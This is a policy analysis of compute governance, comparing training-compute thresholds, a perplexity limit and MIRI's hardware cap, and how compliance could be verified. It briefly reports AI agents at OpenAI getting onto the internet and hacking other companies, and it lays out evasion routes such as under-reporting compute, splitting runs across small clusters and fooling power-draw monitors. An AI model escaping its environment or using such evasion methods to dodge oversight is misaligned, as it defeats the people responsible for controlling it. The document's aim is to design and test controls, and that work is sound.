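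The Act's standard favours a higher threshold, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones, and a model at GPT-4's level no longer comes close to them. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would remove the presumption from models like GPT-5 and leave the Commission with fewer cases. A legislator worried about a fixed danger, such as expert help with a biological weapon, would want a lower threshold, because the compute needed for that help keeps falling. Article 51 of the *AI Act* leaves room for both views, since it requires the Commission to take account of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" so that the threshold reflects the state of the art.

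Experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the threshold, according to Bertuzzi. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which could have reduced the law's reliance on compute. The Digital Omnibus did not change the threshold in July, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it by early December 2026.

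### The case for a rough filter

Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve as a first filter and call them the best tool currently available for that purpose. They regard capability tests as a supplement to thresholds and reject the argument over which is better. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) similarly describes thresholds as a simple way to pre-select models for evaluations, reports and incident monitoring.

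Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, is much more critical. In a 2024 paper quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, she calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

The filter defence works well for harmless models above the threshold. Evaluators can test them and find little to worry about, so the mistake only wastes some effort. The defence also addresses much of the problem of inference and post-training for models the threshold catches, because evaluators can let a model reason for a long time and can test it again after further training.

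It has no comparable remedy for a dangerous model below the line, since nobody is required to examine such a model. Distilled models and fine-tuned open models will often be in that position, and algorithmic progress will put more models there unless the law changes. The Commission can designate such a model or change its threshold, but California's agencies can do neither, so Hooker's criticism applies more strongly to California.

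Heim and Koessler consider "effective compute" a promising alternative. This measure adjusts the FLOP count for improvements in method, so a run using better algorithms gets a higher total. But the right adjustment is hard to choose. Over three years, a twofold yearly improvement multiplies the total by eight, and a sixfold yearly improvement multiplies it by 216. Developers with billions of dollars at stake would have good reason to dispute the rate.

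The defence also depends on what the threshold triggers. An imprecise threshold is tolerable when it triggers safety tests, because the tests correct some of its errors, but a prohibition such as MIRI's leaves much less opportunity for correction.

### Limiting perplexity instead

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit based on what a model has learned. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its score depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

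log-perplexity = −(1/N) × sum of ln(probability given to each actual token)

N is the number of tokens. A perfect predictor would score zero. A model that scores 0.69 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call this score the pre-training loss because they measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

Measuring perplexity addresses one gap in a FLOP count. If a new method achieves the same predictions with a third of the compute, the FLOP count falls but the perplexity does not change, so a company could not use better pre-training methods to get a stronger model past a limit based on perplexity.

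Pachocki proposed "common limits" that developers would agree not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay does not give a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or say what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. The proposal is voluntary, but it would stop development at the agreed limit, which no training-compute threshold in existing law does.

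Nobody knows where the threshold should be. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's data, but does not know what they will be. There may be little time to find out. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's scores for 13 models, in which log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Crossing Pachocki's range would take 11 months at the earlier pace and about seven weeks at the later one. Ord suspects that the change in pace comes from how OpenAI measured the scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

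Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, which its competitors presumably cannot use, and because companies divide text into tokens differently. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion, but the companies would still need to agree on a test text and keep it out of their training data.

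Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, above all because it does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

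Kaplan also thinks developers could game the measure by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as capable. Doing so would have almost no downside for them. A limit on pre-training alone would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its own reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites another point from the same reply, that companies held at the limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

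Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that open models with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at about half the pace of the best open models (between 35% and 75%, allowing for statistical uncertainty). If the leading companies' models followed the same pattern, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that those models would follow it, particularly if companies shifted all their effort to post-training and inference.

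Kaplan would track loss alongside a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the dangers that worry regulators, but a developer has to train a model before anyone can test its final abilities. To act earlier, a government would still need an estimate of training compute, or a forecast based on one, to decide which runs to watch.

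## What does a hardware cap catch, and what does it miss?

A training-compute estimate helps a government only if the developer calculates it and reports it honestly. A hardware cap depends less on the developer's word because it applies to chips, which other companies manufacture, sell and deliver. If a company hides a training run, the chips it uses still count toward the cap.

The cap also applies before anyone switches the chips on. At the efficiency MIRI assumes, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours, whereas the AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would be at the data centre before the run began.

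A hardware cap would also require supervision of a company with a large cluster even if it planned to keep its models secret forever. The AI Act, by contrast, largely exempts research done before a model reaches the market. California's law covers unreleased models but leaves companies to work out for themselves whether they are frontier developers.

### Experiments and inference

A training-compute threshold usually applies to one run or one model, but researchers improve their methods through many small experiments. Suppose a company carries out 1,000 experiments of 9×10²¹ FLOP each. Every experiment is below the 10²² FLOP at which MIRI's draft starts to require approval, yet together they use nine times the draft's limit for a single run. With 16,000 H100s, the company could finish them all in a week. With 16, it would need 18 years. (The draft's training rules partly close this gap, because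 they count a large search over training settings as one run.)

Some experiments need a lot of hardware but very few operations. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), a study by a MIRI researcher, gives the example of ZeRO, a 2020 method for dividing a model's training data structures among many chips. Developing ZeRO took a negligible number of operations, but its inventors tested it on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. A cap of 16 chips would have stopped them from running that test without supervision, while no training-compute threshold would have affected them.

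Inference is the largest activity that existing thresholds leave out. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the laws that use training-compute thresholds and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. A hardware cap restricts inference indirectly, by limiting how many copies of a model someone can run at once. 100,000 H100s can run about 6,000 times as many copies as 16 H100s can. The limit matters most if the danger comes from large numbers of copies working together, for instance on a cyberattack.

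### Weather models and gaming computers

A cap on chips applies whether they run a weather model or a language model. A weather service's supercomputer and an AI company's cluster may be equally fast, and both would exceed MIRI's limit many times over. With only a cap, a legislature would have to either ban large computers altogether or register them without restricting their use. It therefore needs a second rule about use. In MIRI's draft, the limits on training and research serve that purpose, and the cap puts the chips where inspectors can enforce those limits.

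The cap also needs a definition of the chips it counts. MIRI's draft covers anything an owner could adapt for AI, but leaves the precise wording to an unwritten annex. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 16 H100s equal about 48 to 160 ordinary PCs. Chips in the same place count together, so a large gaming café or university computer room could be a covered cluster under a broad definition.

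A narrow definition would avoid that result but might let developers train models on chips sold for other purposes. For now, AI chips are fairly easy to distinguish from other chips. Scher and colleagues note that current AI chips have unusually large amounts of fast memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in training. They expect chip designs to change, so the annex would need regular updates.

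### Chips abroad and chips below the limit

A national cap on possession doesn't cover rented chips in another country. If France alone adopted a 16-chip limit, a French company could train on 10,000 H100s in a foreign data centre without possessing any of them. A training-compute threshold handles this case better, because it can apply to the company wherever the chips are.

MIRI's draft deals with the problem by combining the two rules internationally. Each member government must prevent companies in its jurisdiction from carrying out prohibited training, and inspectors monitor every large cluster in a member country, including those that foreign customers rent. Scher and colleagues add that members could refuse to rent chips to customers from non-member countries, or even refuse to let them use AI models remotely.

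A hardware cap would still miss chips in non-member countries. Members would stop selling new AI chips to those countries, but they would keep the chips they already have. Most of the world's AI chips are in US data centres, although *The Closing Window* reports that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. A country outside the agreement would be a safety risk if it had enough chips for a dangerous training run, even if its share of the world total were tiny.

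Capacity can also grow under supervision, and a government that left the agreement with a million chips could train a prohibited model much sooner than one with 10,000. In their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues therefore let the council limit annual chip production. They give no figure, but say the limit should allow owners to replace ageing chips and expand modestly.

Nobody checks what groups with hardware below the cap train unless evidence of a violation comes from elsewhere. MIRI compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, so the exemption covers groups that can do serious research as well as hobbyists. MIRI accepts this because it thinks training on such a small scale is probably safe with current methods.

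### How fast the limit would have to shrink

That judgement becomes less secure as methods improve. If the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, 16 chips can do more each year without getting any faster. To give the same protection, the limit would have to fall at the same rate:

equivalent limit after t years = 16 ÷ 3ᵗ

For a limit that stays at 16, the table also shows how long 16 H100s would need to produce a model as capable as one that took 10²⁴ FLOP when the cap began.

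| Years after the cap begins | H100s that give the original protection | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 2 years |
| 1 | 5.3 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.8 | 81 days |
| 3 | 0.6 | 27 days |

After three years, a single H100 would exceed the limit. By MIRI's comparison with consumer hardware, the limit would fall to the level of one ordinary PC after about 3.5 to 4.5 years. Scher and colleagues foresee this and say that monitoring people's home computers would be wrong even if it worked.

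The result depends heavily on how fast the compute needed falls. If it halves each year, the limit reaches one chip after four years, but if it falls sixfold a year, the limit drops below one chip in about 19 months. A cap on small clusters might last longer than the formula implies if recent improvements have mostly benefited very large training runs, as some research suggests.

The draft measures holdings in H100-equivalents, so faster chips don't create the same problem. But they may do the same work for less money and electricity, which would make an illegal cluster easier to afford and hide.

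Better methods weaken training-compute thresholds too, and governments can respond by lowering the thresholds. A lower threshold mainly affects people who want to train models, whereas a lower hardware cap affects everyone who owns the newly covered chips, even if they use them for something else. The authorities also have to find all of them. Researchers outside MIRI share this concern. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites earlier research by Sastry and colleagues, who describe compute as becoming "somewhat less governable" each year for the same reason.

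### Why MIRI would restrict research

MIRI proposes restricting research to slow the improvement of AI methods. Scher and colleagues call this "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that AI improves through both larger training runs and better methods, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other.

A hardware cap might limit research into new training methods as well as training runs, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. To test this, Barnett catalogued 36 methods used in pre-training two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors. From the paper that introduced each method, he estimated the speed of the hardware and the total FLOP used in the experiments, where the paper gave enough detail. He then estimated how many of these methods researchers could have developed under various caps.

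A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, and MIRI's cap of 16 no more than that. The inventors of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, trained all the models in their paper on one machine less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

These figures could understate or overstate how much research a cap would block. Published papers leave out most failed experiments and many later tests at full scale, so the researchers probably used more compute than Barnett counted. But researchers under a cap could run their chips for longer or design experiments that need less compute. The hardware used to develop new methods was growing by a factor of about 2.1 a year. If that continued, developing the typical innovation of 2028 would involve about 1,000 H100s, and a tight cap would hinder more research than it would have in the past. Even so, the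 study gives good reason to doubt that a hardware cap could stop algorithmic progress by itself.

MIRI worries about sudden advances as well as steady ones. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery would immediately let about two chips do what had taken 16, the number allowed under a 16-chip limit, and governments might have no warning. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little computing power that neither a cap nor a training-compute threshold would restrain it.

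The draft therefore restricts research into better general-purpose training methods, training across scattered hardware, and more efficient AI chips and ways of making them. Officials would classify each restricted topic as banned or controlled, with monitoring for the controlled ones. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

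### If research continues in secret

Research restrictions would probably be only partly effective. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, another MIRI study, considers a partial slowdown more realistic than a complete stop. After corresponding with Scher and colleagues, he assumes that training methods would still improve by 50% a year under their agreement.

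At that rate, the equivalent of a 16-chip limit falls to about seven chips after two years and below one after nearly seven years. Without research restrictions, it falls below one after two and a half years, at the threefold rate. The restrictions would add more than four years, a large gain, but MIRI wants an agreement that can last for decades. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or find another way to supervise small holdings.

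To know when to lower the limit, officials would need to know how good the best methods were. The draft lets them test models from supervised training runs and adjust the limits according to the results. This would detect improvements that researchers use openly. But a group with a secret method would have good reason to keep it out of supervised runs, where inspectors check the code against a list of approved techniques. Officials would then set limits based on the methods they knew about, and those limits would be too high for the group they most needed to restrain.

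Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would notice a large secret programme with many researchers and chips. They are less confident that it would notice a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary hardware. The cap would offer little protection against such a group, which might never need more than 16 H100s.

### Adding a limit on memory

Rahman also modelled groups of small clusters, each within MIRI's hardware cap, and found that together they could exceed the training thresholds in existing and proposed laws. MIRI's draft already makes such groups illegal because it counts chips networked to work together as one cluster, so the difficulty is finding them.

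Rahman proposes adding memory to the definition of a covered cluster. MIRI's draft measures only speed, but memory limits the size of the model that a cluster can hold during training. Under the amendment, a cluster would need supervision if it exceeded either the speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes (80 gigabytes each).

Anyone trying to evade the rules would then have to accept a less capable model or operate many more sites. The change would affect few other people. Research workstations with four to eight chips and standard eight-chip servers would stay below the limit, as would graphics-rendering farms that use a different type of memory.

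The amendment makes evasion harder but not impossible, so Rahman combines it with a chip registry, whistleblower programmes, short-notice inspections and conventional intelligence work. The registry would record who owns each AI chip and when it changes hands. Scattered clusters need more chips in total than a single large one, and the registry would make it harder to collect them unnoticed. Ideally the chips would also report their locations, but current chips lack the necessary mechanism and would remain in use for years.

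Whistleblower programmes help because a network of many sites needs more employees than one data centre, and any of them might report it. Rahman would reward people who report illegal training runs, following the model of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial violations 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in 2026, would offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports.

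He rates both the registry and whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups. Against governments, he rates the registry as moderately effective and whistleblower programmes as weak, since a foreign programme has difficulty reaching people who work on a state project. Both measures would therefore work better against a company that splits up its hardware than against a government that does. *The Closing Window* also suggests a memory limit. If that limit proved insufficient, the paper says, governments could lower the cap on speed, though this would require more intrusive tracking.

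### When running a model is the danger

All of this assumes that governments mainly need to control training. Scher and colleagues say their plan would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today". They first wrote this in November 2025 and kept the phrase in the version published in July 2026. The plan lets people keep running existing models because MIRI did not consider 2025 models dangerous enough to need controls on inference.

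The condition fails if a model can cause a catastrophe when somebody runs it, or if it can do much of the work of AI research. In the second case, the model could discover better training methods despite restrictions on human researchers, which would weaken every limit in the agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would then have to control inference as well as training.

Stopping people from running a dangerous model would be far harder than stopping them from training one. *The Closing Window* estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the largest open models take up about 1,000 gigabytes and fit in the memory of 16 H100s, so neither MIRI's cap nor Rahman's amendment would stop a small group from running a dangerous open model. To prevent that, governments would have to supervise any cluster large enough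 to run the model, and check either that the owner was not using it for prohibited work or that the chips ran only approved models.

Deleting the model would not restore the earlier situation, because training normally produces many copies on different machines and nobody can reliably prove to a rival government that none survive. The condition can fail even without further training. Scher and colleagues point out that new ways of prompting an old model might make it much more capable.

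By late 2026 the condition looked much less secure than when MIRI wrote it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking the first anniversary of the book of that name, reports that Anthropic's model Mythos had shown nation-state-level hacking ability by March. It also reports that AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet soon after May and hacked other companies in July.

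These events show that running a model can do serious harm, but they don't show that any current model could cause the kind of catastrophe MIRI has in mind. *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, still describes existing systems as not catastrophically dangerous. But its definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that could substantially help develop a dangerous successor, so the condition could fail well before any model threatens humanity directly.

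How well a hardware cap limits the use of a dangerous model depends largely on who has the weights. If the model exists only on its developer's servers, it runs in large data centres that MIRI's draft would already put under supervision, and inspectors could extend their checks to inference. Once the weights are public or stolen, 16 unsupervised chips may be enough to run it. A hardware cap would still limit how many copies a small group could run. This could slow automated research considerably if progress requires thousands of copies, but it would help much less if a few copies could do great harm.

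Timing is the larger problem. In the November newsletter *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it possible that superintelligent AI researchers will arrive within a year, though he stresses that they may not. MIRI expected negotiations to take one or two years, and its draft then gives governments 120 days to bring the chips into monitored facilities. The models of December 2026 may still meet the condition, but if governments began negotiating now, their agreement would have to deal with the models of 2028. It should therefore include controls on inference from the start, and a plan for small clusters that can run whatever models have been released by then.

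## How could compliance with each rule be checked?

Regulators enforcing a training-compute threshold depend mainly on the developer's own estimates. Under the AI Act, the provider estimates its training compute and notifies the European Commission. California's SB 53 requires no such notice, so the state will usually learn of a frontier model when the developer publishes a transparency report at release. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on companies' own figures. None of them has an independent technical method for checking those figures or finding unreported runs.

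The AI Act's deadline starts when a provider knows that its model will cross the threshold, but when a provider knows this is debatable. A company plans its chip capacity 3 to 12 months before training, with only a rough idea of the model. It usually settles the design through small experiments 2 to 6 weeks before training, and commits its chips to the run in the last two weeks. Erben and colleagues recommend notification in those last two weeks, when the estimate is reliable but most of the computing has yet to happen. They would ask providers to report the number and type of chips, the share of peak speed they expect the chips to reach, the number format, and the shortest and longest durations they have planned for the run.

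### Two ways to estimate training compute

Those details are the inputs to the first estimation method, which multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed achieved. The second method multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six, because each token takes about six operations per parameter. About two of these run the token through the model, and about four work out how to adjust the parameters.

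Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The second method gives 6 × 4.05×10¹¹ × 1.56×10¹³, or 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used 16,384 H100s. Assuming they ran for 70 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak, the first method gives 16,384 × 9.9×10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 6.05×10⁶ seconds, or 3.9×10²⁵ FLOP.

The close match depends on the assumed duration and efficiency. An outsider who knew only the number of chips would have to allow for anything from 60 days at 20% of peak, which gives 1.7×10²⁵ FLOP, to 120 days at 60%, which gives 1.0×10²⁶. The whole range is above the EU's threshold, so the outsider could tell that the model belonged in the systemic-risk category. The top of the range just reaches California's threshold, so the chip count alone would not be enough to determine whether the model fell under SB 53.

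With better information, the methods usually give similar estimates. Erben and colleagues cite earlier research in which the results differed by at most a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some inputs. The estimates differ because the methods count different things. The hardware method includes everything the chips did, whatever the training technique, but it cannot separate two jobs that share a chip. It also misses work done on other companies' chips, such as generating private synthetic data through a rival's paid service, which the Commission's guidelines would count.

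The model method can assign operations to each stage of training. It needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, and it undercounts operations when the training texts are very long. It also requires the model's design and the size of its dataset, which companies guard more closely than their chip numbers. For these reasons Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation, but would make providers report both.

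### Checking a number that a developer reports

If a provider reports two estimates of its training compute, a regulator can compare them. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of false reporting, whereas a twofold gap can be innocent. A provider that used 1.8×10²⁵ FLOP could therefore report 9×10²⁴, just under the EU's threshold, and the discrepancy would look like ordinary estimation error. A provider willing to invent consistent inputs for both formulas could hide more compute. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing documents without access to the hardware cannot expose this kind of fraud.

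Electricity use provides a third estimate. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 16,384 of them running for 70 days use about 19 gigawatt-hours, excluding cooling. The AI Act already requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, and a company that reported only half its compute would have to explain why it used so much electricity.

A regulator can also estimate training compute from test scores, since models trained with more compute generally do better. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This could lead to false accusations of under-reporting, because better training methods also raise scores. DeepSeek-V3, for example, matched or beat GPT-4 with about a sixth of the compute, so it would have been an obvious candidate for investigation.

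Cloud companies hold better evidence. Their billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which sets an upper limit on how much compute the customer could have used for training on those chips. But around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the AI Act gives the Commission a right to the records. The records are also weaker evidence when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group.

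### Ruling out a run that nobody reported

All of these checks apply only to runs or models the regulator already knows about. To show that no undeclared run took place, inspectors have to account for the work of every sufficiently large group of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a data centre could do its part. The operator records what its chips do, inspectors verify as much of the record as they can, and the operator shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

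The difficulty of checking compliance depends on the threshold. At the efficiency MIRI assumes, an H100 performs about 3.6×10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 281,000 chip-hours. The table compares the chip-hours needed for runs of different sizes with the total a cluster has in 30 days.

| Size of run | H100-hours needed | Share of a month on 10,000 H100s | Share of a month on 100,000 H100s |
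|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 281,000 | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.8 million | 39% | 3.9% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 28 million | More than the cluster has | 39% |

Inspectors enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP could rule out a violation in a given month even if a third of the larger cluster's work that month were unexplained. Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to account for more than 99.6% of that work. Small gaps also add up over several months. If inspectors could never explain 1% of the smaller cluster's work, the unexplained portion would be enough for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP after about four months.

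This accounting works only for chips on the inspectors' list. A company or government with a secret data centre could present perfect records for all its other data centres. Verifying that nobody has broken a training-compute threshold therefore requires knowing where the chips are, even if the law does not limit how many anyone may own.

### What makes chips traceable

Few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces around 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to print them, and three companies produce the fast memory that AI chips use. Scher and colleagues consider production feasible to monitor, though they caution that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

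The chips are also expensive. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million, and a purchase of that size leaves records with the buyer, the seller and their banks. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It has traced only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites.

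Sales records therefore identify a chip's owner more easily than its location. This supports the choice in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* to track chips through the supply chain instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Another reason to track chips is that several small sites might work together as one. However, the records have gaps. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

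Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of any hardware-based agreement into three tasks for governments: bringing newly made chips under supervision, finding existing chips that owners have hidden, and stopping supervised chips from breaking the rules. They then ask which task would fail first if dangerous models came to need fewer chips.

Two of the tasks have a drastic fallback. If inspectors cannot tell what supervised chips are doing, they can have the power cut off. If they cannot track new chips, governments can halt production at the few factories involved. Neither measure helps with an undiscovered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first, although controlling new chips would stop the hidden stock from growing.

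Their survey of eight proposals shows that finding hidden facilities has received less attention than supervising known chips. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors. Two, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* and *Keep the Future Human*, list no method for finding hidden facilities. Only MIRI's draft agreement would gather chips into monitored facilities. The study covers technical feasibility for specialised AI chips and leaves out consumer hardware, legal obstacles and what governments should do after they detect a violation.

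### Finding clusters of different sizes

The table lists MIRI's view of each cluster size alongside the outward signs described by Koopmanschap and Barten and by Scher and colleagues. The power figures assume about one kilowatt per chip, including the rest of the server. The last column contains the judgements of MIRI's researchers, not measurements.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Signs visible from outside | MIRI's judgement |
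|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large site, substations, transmission lines | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside a fairly small building | Intelligence services can probably locate it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | Unclear |
| 100 | 100 kW | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Quite difficult below this size |
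| 16 | 16 kW | Nothing distinctive | Likely to be challenging |

There is little public evidence for these judgements. Koopmanschap and Barten rely largely on a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four misses are too few to show where detection stops working, and intelligence agencies may have better tools. Still, the pattern is consistent with the engineering, since cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts.

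Electricity records narrow the search for large sites. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, though this probably misses some in China. Aluminium smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines use similar amounts of power, but inspectors could visit them, and Scher and colleagues suggest checking every smelter. This approach fails for 100-kilowatt sites because the United States alone has millions of ordinary business customers of that size.

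These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide a cluster. A government could generate its own power for a secret site and disguise the building. In that case, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think outsiders could rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They expect that tracing more owners would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for, which is a very loose upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. It estimates that governments could find 98.5% of the 20.2 million existing chips, which would leave about 300,000 unfound.

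For small clusters, investigators would depend on people and paperwork. Scher and colleagues consider sting operations, black-market monitoring and payments for surrendered chips most useful at 100 chips or fewer, where satellites don't help. They also rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for checking on other governments, whatever the size of the cluster. Rahman, also writing for MIRI, rated the same programmes as weak against state projects. The disagreement matters because governments have the least access to each other's records when a state project is secret.

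Their timetable also conflicts with a deadline in their draft. They expect governments to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters of 16 to 100 would take two years, yet the draft gives governments 120 days to bring every covered cluster into a monitored facility. A government could miss that deadline without trying to cheat, so honest delay would be hard to distinguish from concealment.

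### What the known chips are doing

Counting the chips in a monitored data centre shows what the owner could train, but the same chips can run an existing model for customers one day and train a prohibited one the next. MIRI's draft lists several ways to tell these uses apart, including inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Rerunning the work requires a computing facility that both governments trust not to leak their secrets, and none exists yet.

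A simpler safeguard is to slow the connections between chips, because chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that only run one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. The groups could still generate text but could not efficiently work together on one large training run.

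Whether this is enough depends on the legal threshold. A single group of 128 H100s would need about two and a half years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but only about three months to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. Governments enforcing MIRI's limit would need to require smaller groups or add other checks.

Inspectors could also log the traffic that enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash of all this traffic, a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the contents. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the recorded hashes. The method applies only to known clusters, and the paper does not address undeclared chips.

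Two studies in 2026 used labelled examples to build classifiers that recognise AI training from a chip's electrical behaviour. The classifiers identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy. When operators disguised the training in ways the classifiers had not seen, detection sometimes fell below 50%, although an additional test in one study largely restored it.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that one Nvidia H200 drew during permitted work and flagged anything that departed from the recording, rather than teaching a program to recognize prohibited training. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in nearly nine hours.

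The result depends on a complete and honest recording. If the recording used to fit the monitor leaves out a kind of permitted work that inspectors then use to set the alarm level, the monitor can miss hidden training. Inspectors can expose that mistake by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. This check can fail if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording. Kimpson found that a little such training could stop the monitor from detecting training hidden beside inference, while it still flagged training that ran alone. He tested one chip running one small model, and no operator tried to adapt to the detector, so the experiment supports the idea but does not show that it would work across a data centre run by a hostile government.

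Even a perfect training detector would not detect dangerous inference. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one is not doing prohibited research. If agreements have to cover inference, inspectors will need to know something about the content of a workload as well as its type.

### Controls built into the chips

Chips could eventually do some of this checking themselves. A secure component might count operations, report the chip's location or stop the chip from running without a current licence. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's low-level software. A more ambitious design puts a second, secure processor beside the AI chip, in an enclosure that disables the chip if someone opens it.

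MIRI's researchers consider two to five years the most relevant estimate of how long robust controls would take to develop. The estimate comes from a 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. It assumes that a capable government might secretly try to break the controls but would suffer serious consequences if caught. Less secure versions might take only months. MIRI saw little progress in the year after the report, so it counted from 2025, which gives a date between 2027 and 2030.

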